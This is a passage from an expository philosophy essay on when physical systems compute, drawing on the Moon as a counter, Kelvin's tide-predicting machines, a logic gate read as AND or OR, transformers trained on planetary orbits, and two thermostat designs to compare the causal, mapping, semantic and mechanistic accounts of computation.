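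Now suppose we check every 3.415 days, an eighth of an orbit. The Moon moves 45 degrees between checks, so from anywhere in one sector it always moves to the next. The sector number is then a *counter modulo 8*, which adds 1 at every step and returns to 0 after 7.

Nima Dehghani, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a condition in *Autonomous Physical Computation* that separates the two cases:

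Π ∘ F = G ∘ Π

F is what the system physically does in one step. Π is the coarse-graining, which here gives the sector for each position. G is the abstract rule, which here is "add 1, and go from 7 to 0". The circle means that we apply the right-hand operation first. So on the left of the equation we let the Moon move and then read off its sector, and on the right we read off its sector and then apply the rule on paper. The Moon implements the rule if both routes always give the same answer. Mathematicians say in that case that the operations *commute*. For a Moon at 10 degrees:

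- move, then read: 10° → 55° → sector 1;
- read, then apply the rule: 10° → sector 0 → 1.

No rule can satisfy the condition with a one-day step, because it would have to take sector 0 to both sector 0 and sector 1. Dehghani calls this failure *representative dependence*, since the result depends on which of the grouped states the system is in.

Finer sectors reduce the error but don't remove it. If we use 360 sectors of one degree each, the Moon crosses 13.2 of them in a day, so it lands either 13 or 14 sectors further on. An automaton that always chooses 13 falls about 5 degrees behind in a month. The rounding error disappears only if each step carries the Moon across a whole number of sectors, and a step that works for the Moon may not work for other bodies. The Earth goes round the Sun in about 106.95 steps of 3.415 days, so if we cut its orbit into sectors one step wide, the last sector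 is narrower than the rest.

Campbell and Yang could answer that enough rulers will keep the errors as small as anyone likes for as long as anyone likes, and that NASA's computers do no better. That seems fair, but then the automaton is only a very good approximation to the Solar System, and the question was what follows from having such an approximation. Their argument from the counterfactual account doesn't have this problem, because its mapping M uses the exact quantities without rounding.

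The small counter is probably a better answer to Copeland than the large automaton. Its architecture is a single register with eight values, and its algorithm is to add 1 and return to 0 after 7. We can number the sectors in advance, and the rule holds wherever on the orbit the Moon starts, but not on a different orbit. If the Moon moved in a circle 10 per cent further out, it would take about 31.5 days to go round and would cover only 39 degrees in 3.415 days, so the count would go wrong. Dehghani's condition allows for this because it applies to a stated range of physical states. Within that range, the Moon executes an algorithm, though not one that an astronomer would use to find its distance or speed.

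### What the counter lacks

An electronic counter corrects small errors. If 0 volts stands for 0 and interference raises the voltage to 0.2, the circuit brings it back down before the error can affect the count. Nothing corrects the Moon's position in this way. The sectors of its orbit touch, so positions at 44.99 and 45.01 degrees have different labels even though they are only about 130 km apart.

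Dehghani requires the regions that stand for different values to be separated by a gap of more than twice the uncertainty in the system's state. We can add gaps to the orbit by ignoring the edges of the sectors, so that 10 to 35 degrees counts as 0, 55 to 80 degrees counts as 1, and so on. The operations still commute. But if something nudges the Moon from 35 to 36 degrees, it will be at 81 degrees at the next check, then at 126, and it will remain one degree outside the right region every time. For noisy systems, Dehghani requires that a state which starts slightly outside one region very probably ends up inside the next. The Moon doesn't meet this condition, and further nudges can add to the error.

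The Moon doesn't supply the steps either. Nothing happens to it every 3.415 days, so an observer has to time them. If the observer checks every 3.4 days instead, the Moon moves about 0.2 degrees less than a full sector between checks, and a count that started with the Moon in the middle of a sector goes wrong after a little over a year.

The Moon's real orbit is an ellipse, and the Moon moves faster when it is nearer the Earth. In 3.415 days it covers about 50 degrees at the near end and 40 at the far end, so equal sectors no longer work. We could draw unequal sectors so that the Moon spends an eighth of its orbital period in each, but we would have to calculate in advance where it will be at each check. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, David Wolpert and Jan Korbel note that people usually want no substantial computation hidden in the mapping itself, and they suggest limiting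 the time or memory that encoding and decoding may take. Drawing the sectors of an ellipse is easy for a computer and would fall within most such limits, but it takes more calculation than adding 1, which is all the counter does.

The robust mapping account, which excluded the rock, seems to admit the idealised orbit as a counter but probably not the real one. In the idealised counter, a Moon at 10 degrees and a Moon at 40 degrees are both at 0 now and will both be at 1 next. Knowing the exact position therefore doesn't help us predict the count any better than knowing the label, so the account's third condition seems to be met. With a 3.4-day step, the condition would fail because we could also use the exact position to predict when the count will slip.

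Another difference is that no part of the Moon reads the count. Dehghani's main subject is *closure*, his condition for autonomous computation. A closed system has a part that registers the system's state and selects what the system does next. He tests the idea on a droplet that bounces across a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that later steer the droplet, so the bath holds a temporary record of its path. When experimenters shift the timing of the bounces by half a cycle, the droplet briefly retraces its path and erases the record as it goes. Dehghani says the system writes, stores, reads and erases the record, but he doesn't consider it an autonomous computer, because the experimenters make the shift.

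The Moon does much less than the droplet. It behaves the same way in every sector, and nothing in it detects sector 5 and switches to another operation. The direction of the Earth's pull changes as the Moon moves, but Dehghani distinguishes this kind of feedback from selecting an operation. He also says that closure tests autonomy, not computing power, since a controller that alternates between two operations forever would pass. So the missing readout shows that the Moon is not an autonomous computer, but leaves open whether it computes in some other sense.

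Finally, on the mechanistic account, a system computes only if computing is its function, and counting is not the Moon's function. If a passing star altered the Moon's orbit, our count would be wrong, but the Moon would not have malfunctioned.

### Accepting that the Moon computes

Some philosophers say that the Moon computes. They hold *limited pancomputationalism*, the view that every physical system performs at least one computation, determined by its objective properties. This is far weaker than the claim that every physical system performs every computation. Under the limited view, the Moon's period and the laws of motion determine what it computes, regardless of how we label its states.

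Campbell and Yang recommend this view mainly because the counterfactual account is simple and its rivals have problems. If computing requires an interpreter with a mind, then using computation to explain minds is circular. If it requires natural purposes, we need an account of what those are, and Campbell and Yang doubt that anyone has given one.

Campbell and Yang also answer the complaint that people don't ordinarily say planets compute. They accept that the counterfactual account is useless as an analysis of the everyday word. They want the notion of computation used in the computational theory of mind, which holds that people have the mental states they have because of what their brains compute. That theory can be true whether or not the Solar System computes, as long as it doesn't compute what a brain does. Piccinini objects that, on this account, computational explanation is no different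 from ordinary causal explanation. Campbell and Yang accept this too, since they think a computational explanation of the mind ultimately explains it by the brain's causes and dispositions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another of Piccinini's objections, that any moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions. If we divide the Moon's orbit into two halves, label them 0 and 1, and check every 13.66 days, the Moon alternates between 0 and 1, so it fits the description of a NOT gate with feedback, which the rock did not. If we use sixteen sectors and check about every 1.7 days, it counts modulo 16. A defender of limited pancomputationalism has to say either that the Moon performs all these computations at once or that one of them is privileged.

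The first answer seems harmless for these counters. If we look at the sixteen-sector counter at every second step and merge its sectors in pairs, we get the eight-sector counter, so the two are hardly rival claims about the Moon. The encyclopedia describes a version of the view, which it attributes to Scheutz, in which a system can perform a few computations as long as some of them encode the others in this sort of way. Wolpert and Korbel treat it as normal for a system to perform many computations. They ask how to find the whole set that a given system performs, and sketch a proof that this set is infinite for some systems.

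Anderson and Piccinini raise a different objection, aimed at some limited pancomputationalists' claim that what a system computes is its causal structure. Even in a purpose-built computer, engineers have to ignore much of the physical activity when they label a circuit's states as 0s and 1s. Describing the Moon as a counter likewise leaves out its distance, its speed and the force that keeps it in orbit. This counts against identifying the computation with the whole causal structure, although a defender could make the weaker claim that a computation reflects part of it.

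The encyclopedia also asks what is left of computer science and cognitive science if rocks and planets compute in the same sense as laptops. Defenders usually reply that the particular computation is explanatory, and that the bare fact of computing explains nothing. This reply is reasonable, but it means we learn rather little from their concession about the Moon. We got the counter by dividing the Moon's period by eight, and learned nothing from it that we didn't know from the period. Limited pancomputationalism supports only half of the inference from a successful model to a computing system. If the counterfactual account is right, an accurate model of the Moon does show that the Moon computes the function in the model, but not that it uses the model's method. For example, the Moon clearly doesn't take the model's one-day step along the tangent.

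Some physicists claim that the universe itself is a computer, with the Moon as a part of it. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, which would mean that every fundamental physical quantity comes in discrete units at some scale too small to observe. Because ordinary automata have difficulty reproducing quantum effects, Seth Lloyd and others prefer a quantum computer. Supporters often add that the physical world consists of computation or information, an idea that John Wheeler put as "it from bit". *Pancomputationalism* (2025) quotes the philosopher Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic as saying that "every natural process is computation in a computing universe". The Stanford Encyclopedia finds little positive evidence for any of this and notes that nobody has plausibly explained how pure computation could give rise to physical qualities and causes. Even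 if the universe were an automaton, its cells would follow some rule that physicists have yet to find, rather than the astronomers' program. The Moon's orbit would be a large pattern in those cells that the equations of motion describe only approximately.

### Following a rule and fitting one

The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared organisms with planets in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Rules describe the behaviour of both. He argued that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of that rule is one of the causes of its behaviour. As far as anyone knows, this is not true of planets.

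A program that predicts the Moon's motion contains the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and a programmer can change the exponent from 2 to 3. If the program measures distance in kilometres, the simulated Moon then flies off in an almost straight line, even though nothing else has changed. We can't make the same change to the real Moon, because no part of it contains the exponent. We could in principle change its speed or its distance, but the same law would still apply.

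Fodor's contrast excludes too much to serve as a definition of computing. An AND gate doesn't contain a representation of the rule for AND, only wiring that makes it behave in accordance with the rule, yet nearly everyone says it computes. Campbell and Yang's point about the welded switch also applies, since an engineer can often move a rule from stored instructions into fixed circuits without changing what the machine does.

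Fodor's later slogan, "no computation without representation", sets a weaker requirement than the earlier test. The states that a system processes must be representations, but the system need not represent its rules. The AND gate can meet this requirement because its voltages stand for 0 and 1. The Moon's sectors also stand for numbers once we have numbered them. We give them that meaning, but as Shagrir observed, we also give the symbols in a desktop computer theirs. The earlier, stricter test therefore distinguishes the Moon more clearly from the program that predicts it.

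Organisms don't all pass the stricter test automatically. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* describes a cyclist who apparently stays upright by turning the handlebars so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule. The cyclist might fit the rule without representing it, as a falling stone fits a law, or might represent the rule and follow it unconsciously. To find out, we would have to look for a representation of the rule in the cyclist's brain and see whether changing it changes the steering. There is much less reason to look for one in the Moon, since physicists can already explain its path by its position, its velocity and the pull of other bodies.

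## Machines that predict the Moon and the planets

Sailors need to know when a harbour will be deep enough to enter, which depends on the Moon and, to a lesser extent, the Sun. From the 1870s until the 1960s, machines made of wheels and pulleys produced many tide tables. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed the first one with Edward Roberts of the Nautical Almanac Office, and a London firm built it in 1872–73. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, counts more than 30 such machines around the world.

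Nearly everyone would say that such a machine calculates the tide. But like the Solar System, it is a collection of moving bodies that obey the laws of physics, so we need to know why its motion counts as a calculation if the Moon's doesn't.

### How wheels add cosines

Kelvin's method treats the tide at a port as a sum of regular rises and falls, which oceanographers call *constituents*:

h(t) = h₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + h₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + ...

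Here h(t) is the height of the water above its average level at time t. Each constituent has an amplitude (h₁, h₂), a phase lag that determines when it peaks (g₁, g₂), and a speed, ω = 360°/T, where T is its period. The periods come from astronomy and are the same everywhere. The amplitudes and phase lags differ from port to port, so oceanographers work them out from a record of each port's water level, which can cover a year or less.

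In the machine, each constituent has a wheel with an off-centre pin. The pin slides along a horizontal slot in a T-shaped piece that can only move up and down. As the wheel turns, the height of this piece is the pin's distance from the centre multiplied by the cosine of the wheel's angle, which is one term of the sum. Each T-piece carries a pulley. A metal band, anchored at one end, winds over and under all the pulleys to a pen at the other end, so each pulley takes in or lets out band as it moves. *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III*, from the American Mathematical Society, describes Kelvin's third machine, which has 15 pulleys and a pen that moves exactly twice the sum of their movements.

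Two constituents are enough to show how it works. The main lunar one has a period of 12 hours 25 minutes, or about 12.42 hours, and the main solar one has a period of exactly 12 hours, as INCOIS's *William Thomson's tide predicter* notes. Suppose that at some port their amplitudes are 2.0 m and 0.7 m. The operator sets the pins 2.0 cm and 0.7 cm from the centres of their wheels, starts both at the top, and turns the crank. These are the heights each time the lunar wheel has made the stated number of turns:

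| Turns of the lunar wheel | Time | Lunar part | Solar part | Height of the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 days | 2.0 m | 0.70 m | 2.70 m |
| 7 | 3.6 days | 2.0 m | 0.02 m | 2.02 m |
| 14 | 7.2 days | 2.0 m | −0.70 m | 1.30 m |
| 21 | 10.9 days | 2.0 m | −0.07 m | 1.93 m |
| 29 | 15.0 days | 2.0 m | 0.70 m | 2.70 m |

High water is highest at the *spring tides*, when the two wheels are in step, and lowest at the *neap tides*, when they are half a turn apart. The solar wheel gains 1/12.00 − 1/12.42 ≈ 0.00282 of a turn on the lunar wheel every hour. It takes about 177 hours to gain half a turn, so neap tides follow spring tides by about 7.4 days.

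The machine also introduces its own errors, because gears have whole numbers of teeth and their ratios can only approximate the astronomical ones. For example, gears with 207 and 200 teeth would give periods of exactly 12.42 and 12.00 hours. But the lunar period is closer to 12.4206 hours, and over the 705 or so lunar tides in a year the difference adds up to about 25 minutes. Woodworth says operators usually had to set up the machines again for each year of predictions, partly because of this error and partly because of friction.

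### Encoding, evolving and decoding

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, define physical computing as "the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution". An abstract evolution is a piece of mathematics that leads from a starting point to a result, such as the sum of cosines above. The computation has three steps:

1. *Encode.* Someone turns the abstract starting point into a physical state. The operator sets the pins and the starting angles, or "programmed" them, in the word used by the National Oceanography Centre's *An Inventory of Tide Prediction Machines*.
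2. *Evolve.* The physical system changes by its own laws. The operator turns the crank and the wheels move the band.
3. *Decode.* Someone turns the final physical state back into an abstract result, here by reading the pen's height as a number of metres.

Horsman and colleagues draw this use of a machine and scientific modelling on one diagram, with mathematics along the top and physical objects along the bottom. A scientist uses mathematics to get from one physical state to another. The operator does the reverse, using the wheels to get from one piece of mathematics to another. As in Dehghani's condition for the Moon's sectors, the physical and mathematical routes must lead to the same result, but Horsman and colleagues allow an error small enough for the purpose.

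Kelvin's engineers can compute with the machine only once they have established this agreement and trust their theory of how it works, because a user doesn't know the answer beforehand and can't check it each time. While the engineers are still checking whether the pen draws the sum, they are experimenting on the machine.

To predict a tide, oceanographers describe the sea by a sum of cosines, use the machine to work out the sum, and apply the result to the sea. The prediction can fail because the machine gets the sum wrong, as when a gear slips, or because the sum describes the water poorly. Arthur Doodson, who ran much of the work on these machines at Liverpool, doubted that they could predict tides in estuaries even with many cosine terms. In an estuary, the machine can add the cosines correctly and still produce a wrong table because the description is poor, not because the estuary has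 miscalculated.

For Horsman and colleagues, the difference between the machine and the Moon lies in the encoding and decoding. Something has to do both, and they call it a *computational entity*. It can be a student with a calculator or another computer. It need not be conscious or intend to compute, but it must be capable of the encoding in question. If a cat walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, they deny that the cat is solving the equation.

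They also accept that nothing has been computed if the entity disappears before the decoding. They compare this with Egyptian hieroglyphs, which in their view communicated nothing between the loss of the language and its decipherment. On this view, if a tide machine draws a year of tides and the building burns down before anyone looks at the chart, the machine never computed those tides. This is hard to accept if we want computation to explain what goes on inside the machine, because the wheels turned exactly as they would have if a clerk had read the chart.

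### The Moon as a clock

Navigators used to find the time in Greenwich from the Moon, which moves about half a degree an hour against the stars. They measured its angle from a bright star, then used an almanac to look up the Greenwich time predicted for that angle. If the almanac gave three in the afternoon when it was noon on the ship, the ship was 45 degrees west of Greenwich, since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour.

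The Moon is useful to the navigator, but it doesn't seem to compute by Horsman and colleagues' definition. Reading a time from it is something like decoding, but the navigator hasn't encoded a problem in it. The navigator is taking a measurement, and the people who prepared the almanac had already done the difficult arithmetic.

A person could, however, use the Moon to compute. In the idealised circular orbit with its eight sectors, the Moon moves on by one sector every 3.415 days. To add 5 and 6 modulo 8, the person encodes the 5 by starting when the Moon is in sector 5, then waits about 20 days while it moves on six sectors. The Moon is then in sector 3, which the person decodes as the answer. On Horsman and colleagues' account, the Moon seems to be a computer for those 20 days and to stop being one afterwards, although nothing about the Moon has changed.

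Shagrir reaches a different result because he doesn't require a user. He defends a *semantic account*, on which only systems whose states represent something can compute. His version, the *modelling account*, requires that the system implement some formalism, that its physical quantities represent things in another domain, and that it *mirror* that domain, meaning that relations among its states match relations among the things they represent. In the tide machine, the pulleys represent constituents of the tide and the pen represents the water level. The pen depends on the pulleys as the water level depends on the constituents, so the machine mirrors the tide. The wheels turn smoothly rather than in digital steps, but this doesn't matter on Shagrir's account because he rejects the idea that computers need a special kind of architecture.

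For Horsman and colleagues, a computer reverses the usual direction of modelling, while for Shagrir it is itself a model of something. Shagrir's account suits brains better, because a brain might represent the outside world without anyone setting it up and reading the answer. It also makes the navigator's Moon a plausible case of computing, because the Moon's angle represents the time in Greenwich and the two change together. Shagrir can accept this, since he holds a "very limited pancomputationalism", the view that every physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances. But by the same reasoning, an hourglass would probably compute too.

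Whichever definition we prefer, an operator can set the machine to another problem or run it ahead to next month, and the navigator can't do either with the Moon. By moving the pins, the operator can get the tides for Liverpool or Mumbai, or for a port that doesn't exist. The first machine drew a year of tides for a harbour in about four hours, roughly 2,000 times as fast as the sea, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*.

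### One gate and two functions

Most operators didn't need the whole curve, only the times and heights of high and low water. Woodworth describes how, on many of the machines, they got these from two runs. On the first run they set the wheels to make the pen show how fast the water was rising or falling, and noted when this rate was zero, usually four times a day. On the second run they set the wheels for the height and read it at those times. Someone who saw only the pen couldn't tell whether a reading of three centimetres meant a height or a rate.

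The electronic gate that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage stands for 1, raises the same problem in a simpler form. Here are both readings:

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

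The fourth column is AND and the last is OR. Horsman and colleagues add that the decoding needn't reverse the encoding, and that changing only the decoding can change the computation. If 5 volts means 1 at the inputs but 0 at the output, the same gate computes NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.

Schweizer thinks such examples are typical, since he regards computational descriptions as conventions that depend on an observer's purposes. He says that someone who adopts such a description takes a *computational stance* towards the system. The term follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A spring-driven clock tells the time, but we can also describe it as a temperature detector or a doorstop, and Schweizer thinks none of these descriptions is privileged. He also argues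 that the standard of correctness comes from us. A tide machine with a worn gear still obeys the laws of physics, and its output is wrong only because it differs from the sum that somebody wanted.

Schweizer also argues against the causal account. Someone who works through a Turing machine's program with pencil and paper draws the tape after each step. One drawing doesn't cause the next, yet the sequence on the page is a valid run of the program. This shows that the marks needn't cause one another directly, but not that causes are irrelevant. The person reads each drawing before making the next, so if we count the person as part of the system, each state helps to cause the next.

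Coelho Mollo rejects this dependence on observers. In his view, what a device computes depends on its functional profile, meaning how it responds to different classes of physical states, whatever we call them. The gate has one profile, which is to give the high voltage only when both inputs are high, so AND and OR are two descriptions of a single computation. Shagrir thinks instead that the gate implements both functions at once, so which one it computes in a particular machine must depend on what its states represent.

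I don't think the gate shows that an observer can freely choose which function it computes. The output in one row of its table differs from the other three under any consistent relabelling of the voltages. By relabelling each input and the output separately, we can read the gate as eight of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. "Exclusive or" is not among them, because it gives 1 only when exactly one input is 1, so two of its rows give 1 and two give 0. Coelho Mollo's profile captures what the eight readings share. But to explain why a burglar alarm goes off when either of two doors opens, an engineer also needs to know which voltage stands for an open door.

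For Horsman and colleagues, computation requires a user that encodes and decodes, but that doesn't make whether something computes a matter of opinion. Whether a student is using a calculator is an ordinary fact, and two people who disagree about it can find out by watching the student.

### Computers without a manual

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel call a system a *constructed computer* if it comes with a known code for reading its states, as the tide machine and the gate do. They call it a *non-constructed computer* if a scientist has to infer or impose the code, as with cells and ant colonies. The distinction is not sharp. An engineer might alter a natural turbulent flow to make it perform a different computation. And if we found an alien computer with its manual, we would know the right code even though no human had built the machine.

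Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof that some systems perform infinitely many computations. It concerns natural systems that behave like a *universal* computer, which takes both a program and data as input. Someone who looks only at the starting states that stand for a doubling program can say that the system doubles numbers, while someone who looks only at those for a squaring program can say that it squares them. There are infinitely many programs, so there are infinitely many such readings. This is less troubling than the gate, because the doubling and the squaring start from different states and so aren't rival descriptions of the same run.

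Engineers decide how to feed data into a neural network and how to read its answers. Training then adjusts millions of internal numbers until the answers are good, so the engineers have no guide to what most of those numbers mean. Nobody disputes that the chips running the network compute, but we can still ask whether a network that predicts planets well has learned the law that governs their motion.

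### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun and recorded the positions at regular intervals, a week apart in half of the simulated solar systems and six months apart in the rest. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion *tokens*, the units in which it receives data.

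The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that weren't in its training data. R² measures how much of the variation in the data the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A network that relies on these quantities should easily learn other things that depend on them, so the researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained the network a little further on each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

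Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our Solar System, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

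They conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. This is good evidence that it had no general grasp of force that it could apply to new problems. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicted orbits, because one can predict an orbit without using forces. Kepler did so before Newton was born, by treating the orbits as ellipses.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), suggests that a network can do either. They first investigated why the original network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, it had learned only a rough map of space, and a network that can't recover distances accurately can't work out a force that depends on them.

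They therefore trained new networks on exact coordinates, using simpler data with one planet and one time interval. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely cured this. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and tested whether a simple weighted sum of its internal numbers would give the force or the shape of the ellipse:

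| Past positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The mechanics helps to explain this. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which comes from the force, to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The networks given more positions made more accurate predictions, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have picked the network with the less precise record of the force.

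Liu and colleagues say that the two-position network computes gravitational forces internally. Their test shows that one can read the force off its internal numbers, but not that the network uses the force. Vafa and colleagues warn that one can often read several quantities off a network without being able to tell which of them it uses. Liu and colleagues also note that a researcher has to know what to look for. A more direct test would be to change the numbers that carry the force, leave the positions alone, and see whether the predicted path bends by the amount the formula gives.

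## A thermostat switching a heater

A thermostat has far fewer parts than a network with 109 million adjustable numbers, so we can open one and list everything inside that changes. It is a *controller*, a device that senses a quantity and acts to keep it near a set value. Our example is two thermostats that both turn a heater on when the room cools below 19.5 °C and off when it warms above 20.5 °C.

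The first thermostat contains a strip of brass fixed along a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the joined strips bend one way when the room warms and back when it cools. When the room cools to 19.5 °C, their free end touches an electrical contact and completes the heater's circuit. A small magnet beside the contact then holds them there until the room reaches 20.5 °C, when they pull hard enough to break free.

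The second thermostat contains a sensor and a chip. The chip converts the sensor's voltage into a whole number of hundredths of a degree, so 19.49 °C becomes 1949. It subtracts this from a stored 2000 and gets 51. The chip turns the heater on if the difference is more than 50, turns it off if the difference is less than −50, and otherwise leaves it alone.

### One heating cycle

Let T be the room's temperature, and let u be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Both thermostats follow this switching rule:

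- if T < 19.5, u becomes 1;
- if T > 20.5, u becomes 0;
- otherwise, u stays as it was.

A simple equation describes the room:

dT/dt = −(T − T_out)/τ + h × u

The left-hand side is how fast the temperature changes, in degrees an hour. T_out is the temperature outside, τ is larger the more slowly the room loses heat, and h is how fast the heater would warm the room if no heat escaped. Suppose that it is 5 °C outside, τ is 10 hours and h is 4 degrees an hour. At 19.5 °C the room loses (19.5 − 5)/10 = 1.45 degrees an hour. The heater adds 4, so the room warms at 2.55 degrees an hour. Solving the equation gives the whole cycle:

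| Time | Temperature | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 19.5 °C | Turns on |
| 12 minutes | 20.0 °C | On |
| 24 minutes | 20.5 °C | Turns off |
| 44 minutes | 20.0 °C | Off |
| 64 minutes | 19.5 °C | Turns on again |

The room passes through 20.0 °C twice, once with the heater on and once with it off. The temperature alone therefore doesn't determine what the heater does, so each thermostat needs some kind of memory. In the first, the memory is whether the magnet is holding the strip, and in the second it is a 0 or a 1 stored in the chip.

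Someone with a thermometer and a view of the heater would record the same cycle from either device. Inside, they have little in common:

| Quantity | In the metal-strip thermostat | In the digital thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, T | The strip's bend while the contact is open, and its pull against the magnet while the contact is closed | A number, such as 1949 |
| Target, 20.0 °C | No separate state | The stored 2000 |
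| Margin, 0.5 °C | No separate state | The stored 50 |
| Target minus T | No separate state | The result of the subtraction, such as 51 |
| Heater on or off, u | Contact closed or open | A stored 1 or 0 |
| T_out, τ and h | Nothing | Nothing |

The first device has no separate states for the target and the margin, because the contact and the magnet together fix both switching temperatures. A weaker magnet would lower both temperatures, the upper one by more. In the digital device, an engineer can change the margin from 50 to 30 without changing the target of 2000, and the heater will then switch at 19.7 and 20.3 °C.

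The last row bears on whether we can infer from a model's success that the system it describes computes. The room's equation predicts the cycle to the minute, yet neither thermostat holds a value for the outside temperature, the rate of heat loss or the heater's power. Even the chip, which clearly subtracts, doesn't solve the equation that predicts when it will next switch the heater.

### The mechanistic account

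It seems natural to say that the chip computes and the metal strip doesn't. The mechanistic account, which Piccinini developed and Coelho Mollo amended, has four parts and is meant to explain such judgements without appealing to what a device's states represent.

A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose activities and organisation produce some phenomenon, a definition Coelho Mollo takes from the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson. Both thermostats are mechanisms, and so is the Solar System.

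The mechanism must have a function, or purpose, as a heart does and the Solar System doesn't. Piccinini holds that functions are contributions to the goals of organisms, and in a comment below *Does Every Physical System Compute?* he infers that a computation must be usable. On a rival theory, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that explains why the type has survived. On either theory, a thermostat can have the function of keeping a room warm, since people want warm rooms and keep making thermostats because they work.

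A *rule* is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The device doesn't have to contain a statement of the rule. The switching rule qualifies, with T as the input and u as the internal state.

*Medium independence* requires the rule to depend only on how the states differ along certain dimensions, not on what they are made of. Coelho Mollo says that a digital computer needs two classes of states that it can tell apart, which could be two ranges of voltage or the presence and absence of beer tins.

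A thing doesn't compute just because people can make it from several materials. Corkscrews may be metal, wood or plastic, but Coelho Mollo points out that every corkscrew must be rigid enough to pull a cork. On The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini contrast transport with Morse code. Cars and trains work differently but both move people, while anything that allows short signals, long signals and pauses can carry Morse.

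On this account, a system computes if one of its functions is to process medium-independent states by a rule. Digestion doesn't compute, because it needs food and something that can break food down. A digital thermostat as a whole seems not to compute for a similar reason, since it has to sense heat and switch a current. But its subtractor does compute, because we could replace it with a clerk who reads 1949 from a slip of paper and writes down 51, and the thermostat would still work, though slowly.

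### Getting the sum wrong

The mechanistic account allows for *miscomputation*, in which a system computes but gets the wrong result. Suppose a computer is meant to calculate one function, but a fault makes its outputs fit another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the causal account, the computer simply computes the second function. On the mechanistic account, it has miscomputed the first, because what the computer is meant to do determines which outputs are correct.

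Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, distinguishes miscomputing from not computing. A word processor that shows an "s" when someone types "a" is miscomputing, while a computer whose processors have stopped isn't computing. A thermostat can also fail without miscomputing. If the battery dies, the chip computes nothing. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the room will be too cold even though the chip subtracts correctly.

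For a real miscomputation, suppose that the wire carrying the 32s digit of the chip's answer is stuck at 0. At 19.49 °C the answer should be 51 (110011 in binary), but the fault changes it to 19 (010011), so the heater stays off. The heater comes on only at 19.36 °C, when the difference is 64 and the 32s digit should be 0 anyway. It also goes off too early, at 20.19 °C, because setting the 32s digit to 0 turns −19 into −51 in the binary form chips usually use for negative numbers.

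From outside, this looks like a working thermostat with switching temperatures of 19.36 and 20.19 °C. Someone could deliberately build a thermostat with a chip that switches at those temperatures, and the chip would be computing correctly. A metal-strip thermostat with a displaced contact and a weakened magnet could also switch at those temperatures. It would be faulty, but its fault would be a computing error only if it computes at all.

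### Does the metal strip compute?

The metal-strip thermostat is a mechanism, has a function and follows a rule. It is harder to say whether it processes anything medium-independent, and whether doing so is its function.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of symbols from other strings by a general rule. The chip does this with strings of binary digits, but the metal strip contains no strings, so only the chip computes under this definition. Piccinini's later account also covers analog computers, whose states can vary continuously. Kelvin's tide machine was an analog computer that added cosines with moving pieces of metal, so the strip can't be ruled out just because it is a moving piece of metal.

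Piccinini and Sonya Bahar, whom Maley quotes, give a better reason to exclude it. They say a system can control something by feedback without converting its signals into "an internal medium solely devoted to computing". The digital thermostat converts temperature into digits, works on the digits, and converts the result into a switched current. In the other thermostat, one piece of metal both senses the heat and closes the circuit, so there is no intermediate step that a clerk could do instead.

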